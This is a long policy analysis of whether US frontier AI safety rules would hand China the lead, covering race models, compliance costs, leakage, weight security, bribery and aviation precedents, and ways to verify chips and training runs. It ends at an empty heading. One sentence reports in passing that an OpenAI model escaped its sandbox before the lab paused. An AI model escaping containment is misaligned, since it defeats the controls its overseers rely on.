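Mistral, the leading European developer, faces rules much closer to the proposed American standard than its Chinese rivals do. Because it is based in Paris, it must comply with the EU AI Act wherever it trains its models. For models above the Act's compute threshold, it must assess and reduce systemic risks, maintain security and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights. One outside estimate puts Mistral Large 2, from 2024, at about twice that threshold. Mistral has also signed the Code of Practice, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. On paper, it therefore has stronger duties on catastrophic risk than US federal law gives any American lab. In 2025, Mistral's chief executive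 joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years, so the company evidently expected the rules to be a burden.

### Does China regulate the risks that matter?

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China has already built an extensive system for regulating AI risks, and that global governance need not start with American rules. Since 2023, Chinese chatbot companies have had to test their models and report to the government, which can bar services that fail from China's huge market. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that regulators could also use the existing registry and self-assessments to address frontier risks if they became worried enough.

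Wong and Fedasiuk answer that Beijing has so far treated model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. The 31 risks and the question quotas support this view. A model could pass every required test and still be able to help someone design a pathogen, because the rules don't require anyone to check for that. Some Chinese experts also see little urgency. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

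New requirements would also need people who can test frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that officials with authority in both China and the United States lack that expertise, and that the people who have it are often not in a position to make decisions. Adding a weapons test to the Chinese filing would be fairly easy legally, but the CAC would need help judging the results.

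Chinese developers face heavier duties than American labs on political content and consumer protection, but no binding Chinese rule yet requires them to test for the catastrophic dangers at the centre of the American proposals. American federal law doesn't require such tests either, so the gap would become large only if Congress made them compulsory and Beijing did not. China's mandatory agent standard could narrow that gap for loss of control if the final text requires tests of what agents can do, rather than only better monitoring once they are in use.

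## Whether rules on home labs alone give rivals the lead

If Congress made such tests compulsory and Beijing did not, American labs would have a duty that their Chinese rivals could ignore. Opponents of a standard think this would backfire, for reasons that follow one from another:

1. Safety work takes time, money and computing power that a lab could otherwise spend on making its models more capable.
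2. A rival outside the rule keeps all of these for its own research.
3. The rival therefore closes the gap and may overtake.
4. A less careful developer then reaches the most dangerous capabilities first, and the world is worse off than it would have been without the rule.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts the Trump administration among the critics who argue that rules on home labs alone give rivals the lead. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration said that American companies must be free of red tape if the country is to keep its lead. Some people who want regulation accept part of the argument. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

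Another version of the argument, which doesn't depend on accidents, is that the first country to build a powerful model gets to use it first. Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had patched the vulnerabilities.

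How much of this is right depends mostly on how large the cost is.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team that skimps on safety therefore raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster.

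The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but competition from the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and it would rather do that than lose whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

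Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a rule that binds only one team, but the result follows from their assumptions. In the table, the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, and only the leader must meet a minimum level of safety.

| Minimum for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | Rival | About 0.4 | About 60% |
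| 0.95 | Rival | About 0.65 | About 35% |

A minimum of 0.5 changes nothing, because the leader would have been more careful than that anyway. A minimum of 0.7 holds the leader back just enough for the rival to win by cutting corners, which is what the opponents fear. A minimum of 0.95 holds the leader back so far that the rival can win while taking more care than the leader would have taken without a minimum. That lowers the chance of disaster, but few governments would pass a rule that was sure to lose them the race.

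The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that each unit of safety reduces performance by a full unit. If the reduction were half as large, a leader with the same advantage could adopt complete safety without losing to the rival, whatever minimum the rules set. The model also has each team choose only once and ignores any harm from the losing team's AI, whereas real labs release new AI systems every few months and several can be dangerous at the same time.

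Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anybody is. A testing body that published every lab's scores might therefore make a close race a little more dangerous. It could instead publish only whether each model passed.

### Unequal competitors

Later models let the competitors differ more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Both suffer if it goes wrong. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it deploys early because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the risk to both states, because the laggard then has a chance of winning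 without deploying early.

The effect of a smaller American lead is hard to predict. The United States and China are fairly hostile to each other and their labs are close in capability, so Chinese developers may already have reason to take risks. Slower progress by American labs could even weaken that reason. But an American lab that fell behind would have the same incentive to take risks, unless the rule stopped it.

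In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that one side's caution can affect the other's. The experiment can't show how a company's board or a government would decide.

A government might try to compensate its own labs by subsidising their computing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled how developers who split their spending between safety and performance would respond to different computing prices. They found that subsidising the more careful developer did not reliably make the race safer unless that developer was much more careful than its competitors. A developer that cares only slightly more about safety may spend much of the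 subsidy on performance.

Countries can also have selfish reasons to slow down alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out how bad a country would have to expect a catastrophe to be before it would pause while its rival kept racing. This threshold is different for the leading country and the trailing one. If the expected harm is below both thresholds, each country fears being overtaken more than it fears the catastrophe, and both race.

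### How quickly a lead runs out

Suppose American labs are four months ahead, which is about how far behind Epoch AI found open models to be in May. The table shows how several rules would affect that lead if nothing else changed.

| Rule on American labs | Effect on a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| Each release waits 30 days, and research continues | Falls to about three months and stays there |
| Each release waits 30 days, and the next model waits too | Gone in two years, with a release every six months |
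| All progress slows by 10% | Gone in 40 months |
| All progress slows by 10%, and the rival slows by 5% because it copies the leader | Gone in 80 months |

A fixed delay of a month before each release puts a lab a month behind, and the gap doesn't grow. If the lab had planned releases for January and July, customers would get the models in February and August, still six months apart. A lab slowed by 10% falls another tenth of a month behind every month. A review before release is a fixed delay, though opponents often talk about it as if it were a permanent slowdown.

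Delaying a model's release doesn't have to delay research. While testers work, the lab can use the finished model internally to write code and run experiments, and it can start training the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners but kept using the model itself. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers, who had access to the model, used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025.

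Part of the 30-day delay also holds back rivals, because a Chinese lab can't collect a model's answers for distillation until it can get an account. But the home lab loses a month of sales from its best model, and sales help pay for chips. Some of the wait would overlap with tests that labs already run before release.

Rules on training and internal use are more worrying because they can slow the research itself. If a lab had to stop using a model internally until an outside tester approved it, the delays could add up with each generation of models. To protect both safety and the lead, lawmakers could let internal work continue under security rules and require a stop only when a test reveals a serious problem.

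The last row of the table depends on how much the rival learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this in more detail. In the model, a follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has discovered. It gains less from the leader as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

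In the model, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. The leader could therefore cut the share of computing it gives to research from 50% to just under 1% and never be overtaken, though it would have almost no margin left. Nobody has measured how much Chinese labs depend on American discoveries. The 81% is calculated from the figures of six and 12 months, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Chinese labs plainly make discoveries of their own, and the more they make, the closer the example gets to 40 months.

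### What compliance costs

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to write, test and report. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what this would cost. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about a thousandth to that. People at AI labs told him that paperwork, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs.

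Alexander added another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, the rules he expected campaigners to ask for next. An American lab that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as large. He treats a tenfold advantage in computing as worth one to two years, so by his measure the rules would set American labs back by three to six days.

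Alexander's estimate is rough, since it relies on informal conversations and a guess about one model's budget. It also leaves out rules that could block a release, under which a lab that failed a test and had to retrain might lose months. But even if the estimate is five times too low, the setback would be only about a month.

Industry critics use larger numbers. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. That is a lot of work, equal to 355 engineers working for a year, but it is about half a percent of Meta's workforce of roughly 70,000 at the time. The Act is also a competition law for large platforms and does not require tests for weapons or loss of control. ITIF's figures show that a badly fitting foreign rule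 can tie up skilled people, but they are of little use for estimating how much work a frontier safety standard would require.

A study done for the European Commission before it proposed the EU AI Act estimated that a maker of high-risk products, such as medical software, would pay about €190,000–330,000 to set up a quality-management system if it had none. That could be a serious expense for a small firm, but a frontier lab spends more than that on computing in an hour or two.

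On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes frontier safety rules, which fall on a handful of very rich companies, from laws that fall on the many organizations that use AI. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, would have required schools, hospitals and small businesses to check every year whether the AI tools they use discriminate. Alexander thinks such laws are a bigger threat to American competitiveness because they discourage people from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete mainly on use. People who say that "regulation" will lose the race often have both kinds of law in mind.

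ITIF also says that Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home". They do face the filing rules for public chatbots, but they have stayed within months of the American frontier. This is decent evidence that requirements at launch don't stop a lab from keeping up. It is weaker evidence about an American standard, which would require tests for different risks.

American labs have also kept advancing under domestic rules. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both brought large jumps in cyber ability, came out about three months after SB 53 took effect. The law might have delayed them slightly, but not enough for outsiders to notice.

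The choice of which chips to sell to China probably affects the American lead more than safety rules do. Alexander cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in new computing power from 10–31 times as much as China to about twice as much. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, supported the sales. The estimate predates the H200 approvals and the later halt, so its numbers are out of date. Still, a policy that removes most of the lead is a bigger concern for anyone worried about China than one that shortens it by a few days.

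### Anthropic's pause commitment

Competition can weaken safety even when the law imposes no requirements. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

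This is good evidence that a developer will not hold back alone in a close race, particularly since Anthropic has staked much of its reputation on safety. It is less helpful to opponents of a national standard, because Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, and an American rule would bind them as well. A pledge that makes one company fall behind other American labs might be sustainable if all of them had to keep it.

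Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs that compete for a commercial prize and each spend half their computing on research. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at that pace. If one lab almost stops its research, the other two still spend 35% of their computing on it, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same very low level, the chance falls to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

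The percentages are illustrative, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10% for the risk. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the gain would remain if China did not pause. It does show why a lab might sensibly refuse to pause alone and still ask for a law, as Amodei has.

Financial commitments add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs steady revenue from new models. Labs do sometimes stop anyway, but OpenAI did so only after its model had escaped the sandbox.

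### Risk that moves abroad

Climate economists use "leakage" for emissions that a country's rules push into other countries. For AI, leakage could mean the risk a rule adds abroad divided by the risk it removes at home. A one-country rule lowers total risk as long as leakage is below 1. For example, if an American rule removes ten units of risk at home and adds three abroad, leakage is 0.3 and total risk falls by seven units.

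Gan's model of a leader and a follower can be used to compare rules this way. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table shows each side's chance of causing a catastrophe first and the leakage calculated from those chances.

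| Rule on the leader | From the leader | From the follower | Total | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | |
| 25% of computing goes to safety, taken from customers | 41% | 16% | 57% | 0.1 |
| 25% goes to safety, and research is held to 5% | 11% | 31% | 41% | 0.3 |
| A ceiling on risk in any month | 49% | 47% | 97% | 1.9 |

The rule on safety spending has low leakage because the lab serves fewer customers but doesn't cut research, so it keeps its lead. A ceiling on monthly risk slows the lab only when its work becomes dangerous. That happens late, when both countries' models are very capable, so the ceiling lets a less careful rival catch up at the worst time. Without that rival, the same ceiling would reduce the leader's risk from 75% to 65%.

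Like the ceiling, Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous models would take effect mainly at high levels of capability, but it would apply to release, so a lab could continue its research. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's plan is closer to the risky case in the model.

These numbers illustrate how leakage works and are not forecasts. They start from an 80% chance of catastrophe, and part of the rise in the follower's column occurs only because the leader didn't cause a catastrophe first. They also assume that the danger from both countries ends once one of them finishes, perhaps because its AI can defend everyone. If the follower's danger continues, the total stays at about 99% under the safety-spending rule and 86% when research is limited as well. A domestic rule then does much less, because the follower eventually finishes anyway.

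Safety knowledge can spread abroad along with risk. In the harsher case, where the danger continues, a one-year American pause with more safety research leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance drops to 47%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that safety research has to keep up with the capabilities a lab is developing, and a race gives researchers less time with each generation of models. The benefit isn't guaranteed, because in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states sometimes respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful and riskier version of it.

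Leakage also doesn't measure who ends up with the most powerful AI, which governments care about a great deal. A rule with leakage of 0.3 could make everyone less likely to die in an accident and still give China a military advantage. People who fear Chinese dominance more than accidents could reasonably oppose such a rule, but they would need to show that it would make home labs lose their lead, and a delay of a few days or even a month is unlikely to do that.

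### Security rules and theft

A safety standard can also protect the lead. If a spy copies the weights of an unreleased American model, the spy's country erases a four-month lead at once, without paying to train the model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries that give up regulation to win the race hand their adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. Alexander makes a similar point about SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

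If theft would wipe out a four-month lead, a security rule that delays a lab by one week is worth it when it cuts the chance of theft by at least about six percentage points. A one-month delay would have to cut that chance by 25 points, which is much harder to believe, especially for a lab that already has good security.

Gan's results suggest that keeping secrets can delay a rival more than slowing its own research does. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's advances lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Gan doesn't estimate how difficult or expensive either would be.

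But weight security has limits. Labs already have a strong commercial reason to guard their best models, so a rule adds only the protections they would not have adopted anyway. Weight security also doesn't prevent distillation, which requires only a user account, or stop employees from taking ideas to a new job. Strict file access controls also slow down the researchers who need the files.

The state laws do less to protect the American lead than Alexander suggests, because they don't require developers to meet any particular level of security. A federal standard that required outside specialists to try to break into labs' systems would have a better chance of protecting it, and American labs would benefit even if no Chinese lab adopted the same rule.

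## How a one-country standard can become a shared one

A security rule can be worth adopting even if no other country copies it, but tests for dangerous capabilities do less good if foreign labs don't run them. Supporters of an American standard therefore hope that binding American companies would be a first step towards an international one. The United States has tried this before. In 1977 it banned its companies from bribing foreign officials, though their German, French and Japanese rivals could still do so without committing a crime at home. Twenty years later, those countries signed a treaty to ban it too.

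### The ban on foreign bribery

After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad worth over $300 million. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribes to foreign officials and requires listed companies to keep honest accounts. From the start, it also covered foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, but most foreign competitors were not listed there. Some European governments even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

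American companies complained that they were losing contracts, and economists disagreed about how many. In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), James Hines compared American companies' investment, joint ventures, capital per worker and aircraft exports in countries where bribery was common and in other countries, before and after the 1977 law. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery, though Airbus's growth in the same years makes the aircraft figures hard to interpret.

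Other studies found smaller effects or none. John Graham's *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act: A New Perspective* (1984) found no harm to American exports in the law's first years. Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991) found a modest loss of exports to bribery-prone countries outside Latin America. Shang-Jin Wei's *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (2000) found that corruption deterred American investors no more than it deterred investors from other rich countries. Some companies probably lost contracts because of the law, but the evidence doesn't show a general loss of American competitiveness.

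Congress kept the ban and in 1988 asked the president to negotiate a similar one with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Little happened until the Clinton administration began pressing for an agreement in 1993. The Commerce Department then claimed that foreign bribes had undercut American bidders for about 100 contracts, worth $45 billion, in roughly a year. Outsiders couldn't check the figure because it relied on intelligence reports. Corruption scandals in Europe and a new campaign group, Transparency International, made foreign bribery harder for European governments to defend. In December 1997, 33 countries signed a convention that required each of them to make bribing foreign officials a crime.

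| Step | Year | Years after the American law |
|---|---|---|
| Congress asks for an international agreement | 1988 | 11 |
| Countries sign the OECD convention | 1997 | 20 |
| Congress extends the FCPA to foreign companies that further a bribe while on US territory | 1998 | 21 |
| Siemens pays $800 million to US authorities | 2008 | 31 |
| Airbus settles with France, Britain and the US for €3.6 billion | 2020 | 42 |
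| President Trump pauses enforcement | 2025 | 47 |

Siemens paid German authorities about as much as it paid American ones, and France collected more than half of what Airbus paid. By then foreign governments were punishing their own companies, as the United States had campaigned for them to do. Peer review helped bring this about. Officials from two other member countries examine each government's enforcement and publish their findings. Reviewers criticised Britain after it dropped an investigation in 2006 into arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010.

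The pause in 2025 tested whether the ban could survive without American leadership. On 10 February President Trump stopped new FCPA investigations for 180 days, arguing that enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint prosecutors' task force the following month. In June the Justice Department resumed enforcement under guidelines whose priorities include bribery that takes business from American companies. That November a Guatemalan phone company owned by Luxembourg-based Millicom agreed to pay about $118 million to resolve an FCPA case. The ban outlasted the pause partly because other countries had their own laws by then. But the new priorities also give foreign companies some reason to see the FCPA as a trade weapon.

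AI lacks several conditions that helped the bribery standard spread. America's main competitors in the 1980s were allies that already belonged to the OECD, while its main competitor in AI is China, which has not joined the bribery convention. China made foreign bribery a crime in 2011 but has rarely been known to prosecute it. Companies outside the convention may even have gained from it. In *Leakage in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021), Chapman, Jensen and colleagues found evidence that foreign companies in Vietnam from non-member countries bribed more as enforcement against their competitors tightened.

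A skipped safety test may also be harder to detect than a bribe, which leaves bank records and often a losing bidder who complains. Most importantly, Washington could wait twenty years for a bribery treaty because the harm from a bribe doesn't grow much in that time. A similar wait would be riskier for AI, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

### How countries check each other's airlines

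Aviation's shared standards started with an international agreement, the Chicago Convention of 1944. Under it, countries accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences as long as these meet common minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, writes the standards, and each government enforces them on its own airlines. A country that departs from a standard has to tell the others.

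Some governments signed up but did little to enforce the standards. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and Congress asked how well other countries supervised the airlines flying to the United States. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess the supervisors themselves:

1. FAA inspectors visit the foreign regulator and look at its laws, its staff, their training, and how it licenses and inspects airlines.
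2. They compare what they find with ICAO's standards, which the foreign government has already accepted.
3. A regulator that meets them gets Category 1, and its airlines can apply to fly to the United States as usual.
4. A regulator that falls short gets Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing American flights under closer inspection but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on their flights under their own flight codes.

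The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021. That stopped Aeromexico from adding American routes, no matter how well it maintained its aircraft, while American airlines could keep expanding into Mexico. Mexican airlines therefore had a strong reason to press their government to improve its safety oversight. Mexico changed its aviation law and returned to Category 1 in September 2023.

Trager, Harack and colleagues adapt this model to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an international organisation that would certify countries, leaving each country's own regulator to supervise its labs. To be certified, a country would have to show that its laws met the international standard and that it enforced them. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or were made using it, and could refuse to export specialised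 chips to those countries.

Certifying countries has two advantages over certifying labs. International inspectors wouldn't need to see every model, so the scheme would threaten trade secrets less. A country would also put its whole AI industry at risk by protecting one careless lab, so its other companies would want that lab made to comply.

The import ban is the weakest part. Customs officers can identify an airliner's country of registration, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. German companies are already building Chinese models into their products, so a strict ban could block German machinery because of a decision made in Beijing. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models would be much easier to enforce, but again it wouldn't cover downloaded weights.

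The United States could begin without a treaty, as the FAA did. It could assess foreign AI regulators itself, accept test results from those it approves, and require labs from all other countries to take the American test. But the FAA judges foreign regulators by standards their governments helped write, and no such standard exists for frontier AI. The United States would be judging other countries by its own rules, and it has no federal rules yet.

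Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a similar sequence with chip imports as the reward. National rules would come first, then an international agency to monitor them, and finally an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries the agency had certified. He expects this to take years or decades.

### Making one country's duties depend on another's

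Congress could also write provisions into American law that depend on what other countries do. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's test results. Other clauses could make duties stricter once enough countries adopt them, or suspend them if a rival pulls ahead. Each of these provisions gives somebody a reason to cheat or delay.

Mutual recognition saves labs from taking the same test twice, which gives them a reason to support a common standard. In 2017 the United States and the European Union agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The Food and Drug Administration first had to assess each European country's inspectors, which took until 2019. For AI, the main danger is that a lab applies to the most lenient regulator and uses that certificate everywhere. Governments could reduce this danger by accepting a certificate only from the country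 where the lab does most of its work, and by retesting a few models at random. A regulator might also delay approving a foreign counterpart to protect domestic labs, so any agreement should set a deadline for approval.

Duties that are meant to tighten when other countries join may never do so. In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever other countries did, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The EU never adopted the higher target, and governments could always argue about what counted as comparable. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, set a numerical threshold instead. It took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside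 the treaty, which gave those countries a financial reason to join sooner.

An AI law could instead base its trigger on a share of the world's computing power. On Epoch AI's rough 2025 estimate, the United States had about 75% of it and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. A trigger of 80% would let the United States and its allies start without China, while anything above 85% would give China a veto. The trigger should also depend on evidence that other countries are testing models, because a government could otherwise sign and wait for the American duties to tighten without testing any models itself.

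A clause like this is more attractive to a rival than a climate pledge is, because by joining, China would slow American labs as well as its own. That also makes it more tempting for China to promise to join without meaning to comply.

It is easier to win domestic support for a standard with a suspension clause, which loosens the requirements if rivals do not meet them. OpenAI included one in its safety framework in April 2025, which let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Governments have tried such clauses in arms control. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the United States switched to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its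 next ships because waiting would have delayed them. In 1938 the three countries also raised their limit on the size of battleships to 45,000 tons, while Japan was secretly building ships of more than 60,000 tons.

The treaty's members could not respond properly to what they couldn't see, and the same would be true for AI. Suppose an American rule lapsed whenever the US lead over China fell below three months. In spring 2026, American labs that disliked the rule could have cited the two-month lag in DeepSeek's own benchmarks and ignored CAISI's estimate of eight months. A Chinese lab that wanted its American rivals to stay bound would have reason to hide its best model.

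Such a clause would also relax the rules when the race was closest, which is when labs are most tempted to cut corners. Lawmakers could limit the damage by naming the measure in advance, letting an independent body decide, and making any suspension expire after a few months. They could also restrict the clause to duties that slow a lab down, since there is no good reason to suspend weight security because a rival is catching up.

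### What inspectors could verify without trust

All these arrangements work better if each side can check what the other is doing. Physical things are the easiest to check. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

A large training run needs many chips at one site or a few connected sites. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of peak speed, and they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling. A site of that size is usually identifiable in satellite images from its cooling equipment and power lines. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Anthropic proposes, would need about 3,200 chips and 4 or 5 megawatts, so it would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Moonshot's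 Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 in capability, took an estimated total of fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train.

Counting chips could narrow the gap. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, with serial numbers that match the manufacturer's sales records, and inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, the inspectors have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, but those 100 chips couldn't train a frontier model in a useful time. The method would miss chips that were never on the list, including smuggled ones. China would also have to open Huawei's production records.

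Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing how they are being used. Belfield describes a proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which should make the check easier for a lab to accept.

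Shavit's fuller scheme, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), could also check a declared run. The lab would save copies of the weights during training and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each. The inspector would later pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the result matched. A lab that had trained on different data would struggle to fake a match. But the check requires the real weights and data, so the two governments would need a secure site that both trusted. That would be harder to agree on than the audit inspections of 2022.

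Shared tests are the easiest place to start, at least for open-weight models, because American and Chinese agencies can download the same file, run the same questions and compare results without asking the developer for anything. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks could be the most workable early topic, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to third parties, while each suspects the other of cyberattacks. The US nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for such risks since 2024, but in top-secret conditions that it could hardly share with Beijing. Even unclassified results may not circulate, since Asia Society reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause publication of its model evaluations.

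| What one side wants to know | Best available check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Satellites, power records | Smaller or scattered sites |
| How many chips a country has | Sales records, random inspection | Smuggled chips, undeclared production |
| Whether a declared training run was honest | Rerunning part of it at a secure site | Runs that nobody declared |
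| What an open-weight model can do | Both sides run the same test | Later versions, skills the test doesn't cover |
| What a closed model can do | Testing with the lab's cooperation | A different model kept for internal use |
| How a lab uses its models internally | Inspectors working inside the lab | Work at secret or military sites |
| Better training methods | None | Almost everything |

The last row qualifies the rest of the table. Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep needing more computing power, and accepts that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling. Inspectors cannot count improvements in algorithms, and a better training method can allow developers to use a smaller, less visible data centre. Copies of a model are also hard to count, so an agreement to delete a model would be almost impossible to verify.

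### Proposals from the labs, China and Britain

OpenAI's proposal of 21 September 2026 deals mainly with what to measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that it focuses on recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems that do more and more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. It wants common standards on three subjects:

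- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research inside a lab happens without people
- which automated research should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with shared levels of severity

CAISI and national industry bodies would run the process, building on AI safety institutes in countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. Constantin's list of countries doesn't include China. The first two subjects concern internal use, which most existing rules barely cover and which outsiders find hardest to verify. Common definitions would still help, because two governments can't compare how automated their labs are until they measure it the same way. But adoption would be voluntary, so the proposal resembles ICAO's standards with no equivalent of the FAA's assessments.

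Amodei put more weight on who does the checking. His 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. Labs would first let outside evaluators work inside the company, then coordinate with one another on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The order makes sense because evaluators inside a lab could see internal use that satellite images and chip counts don't reveal. They could also give a foreign government some assurance about what American labs were doing, if that government believed them. The second step is riskier if it happens long before the third, because American labs would slow down together while Chinese labs carried on.

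In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed China's own candidate for a global institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government said it hoped to base the organization in Shanghai and stressed help for developing countries. China and its partners could use it to agree on tests. If it certified models and an American-led group did the same, countries might face two sets of certificates, and labs could choose whichever was easier to get. The two groups could still recognise each other's results on a few subjects, such as biological weapons, without merging.

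Britain wants to bring the United States and China into one agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20, which includes both countries, will adopt a "pact" on common AI standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what form the pact would take. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, so Burnham will probably begin with private talks when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026.

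### The US-China dialogue

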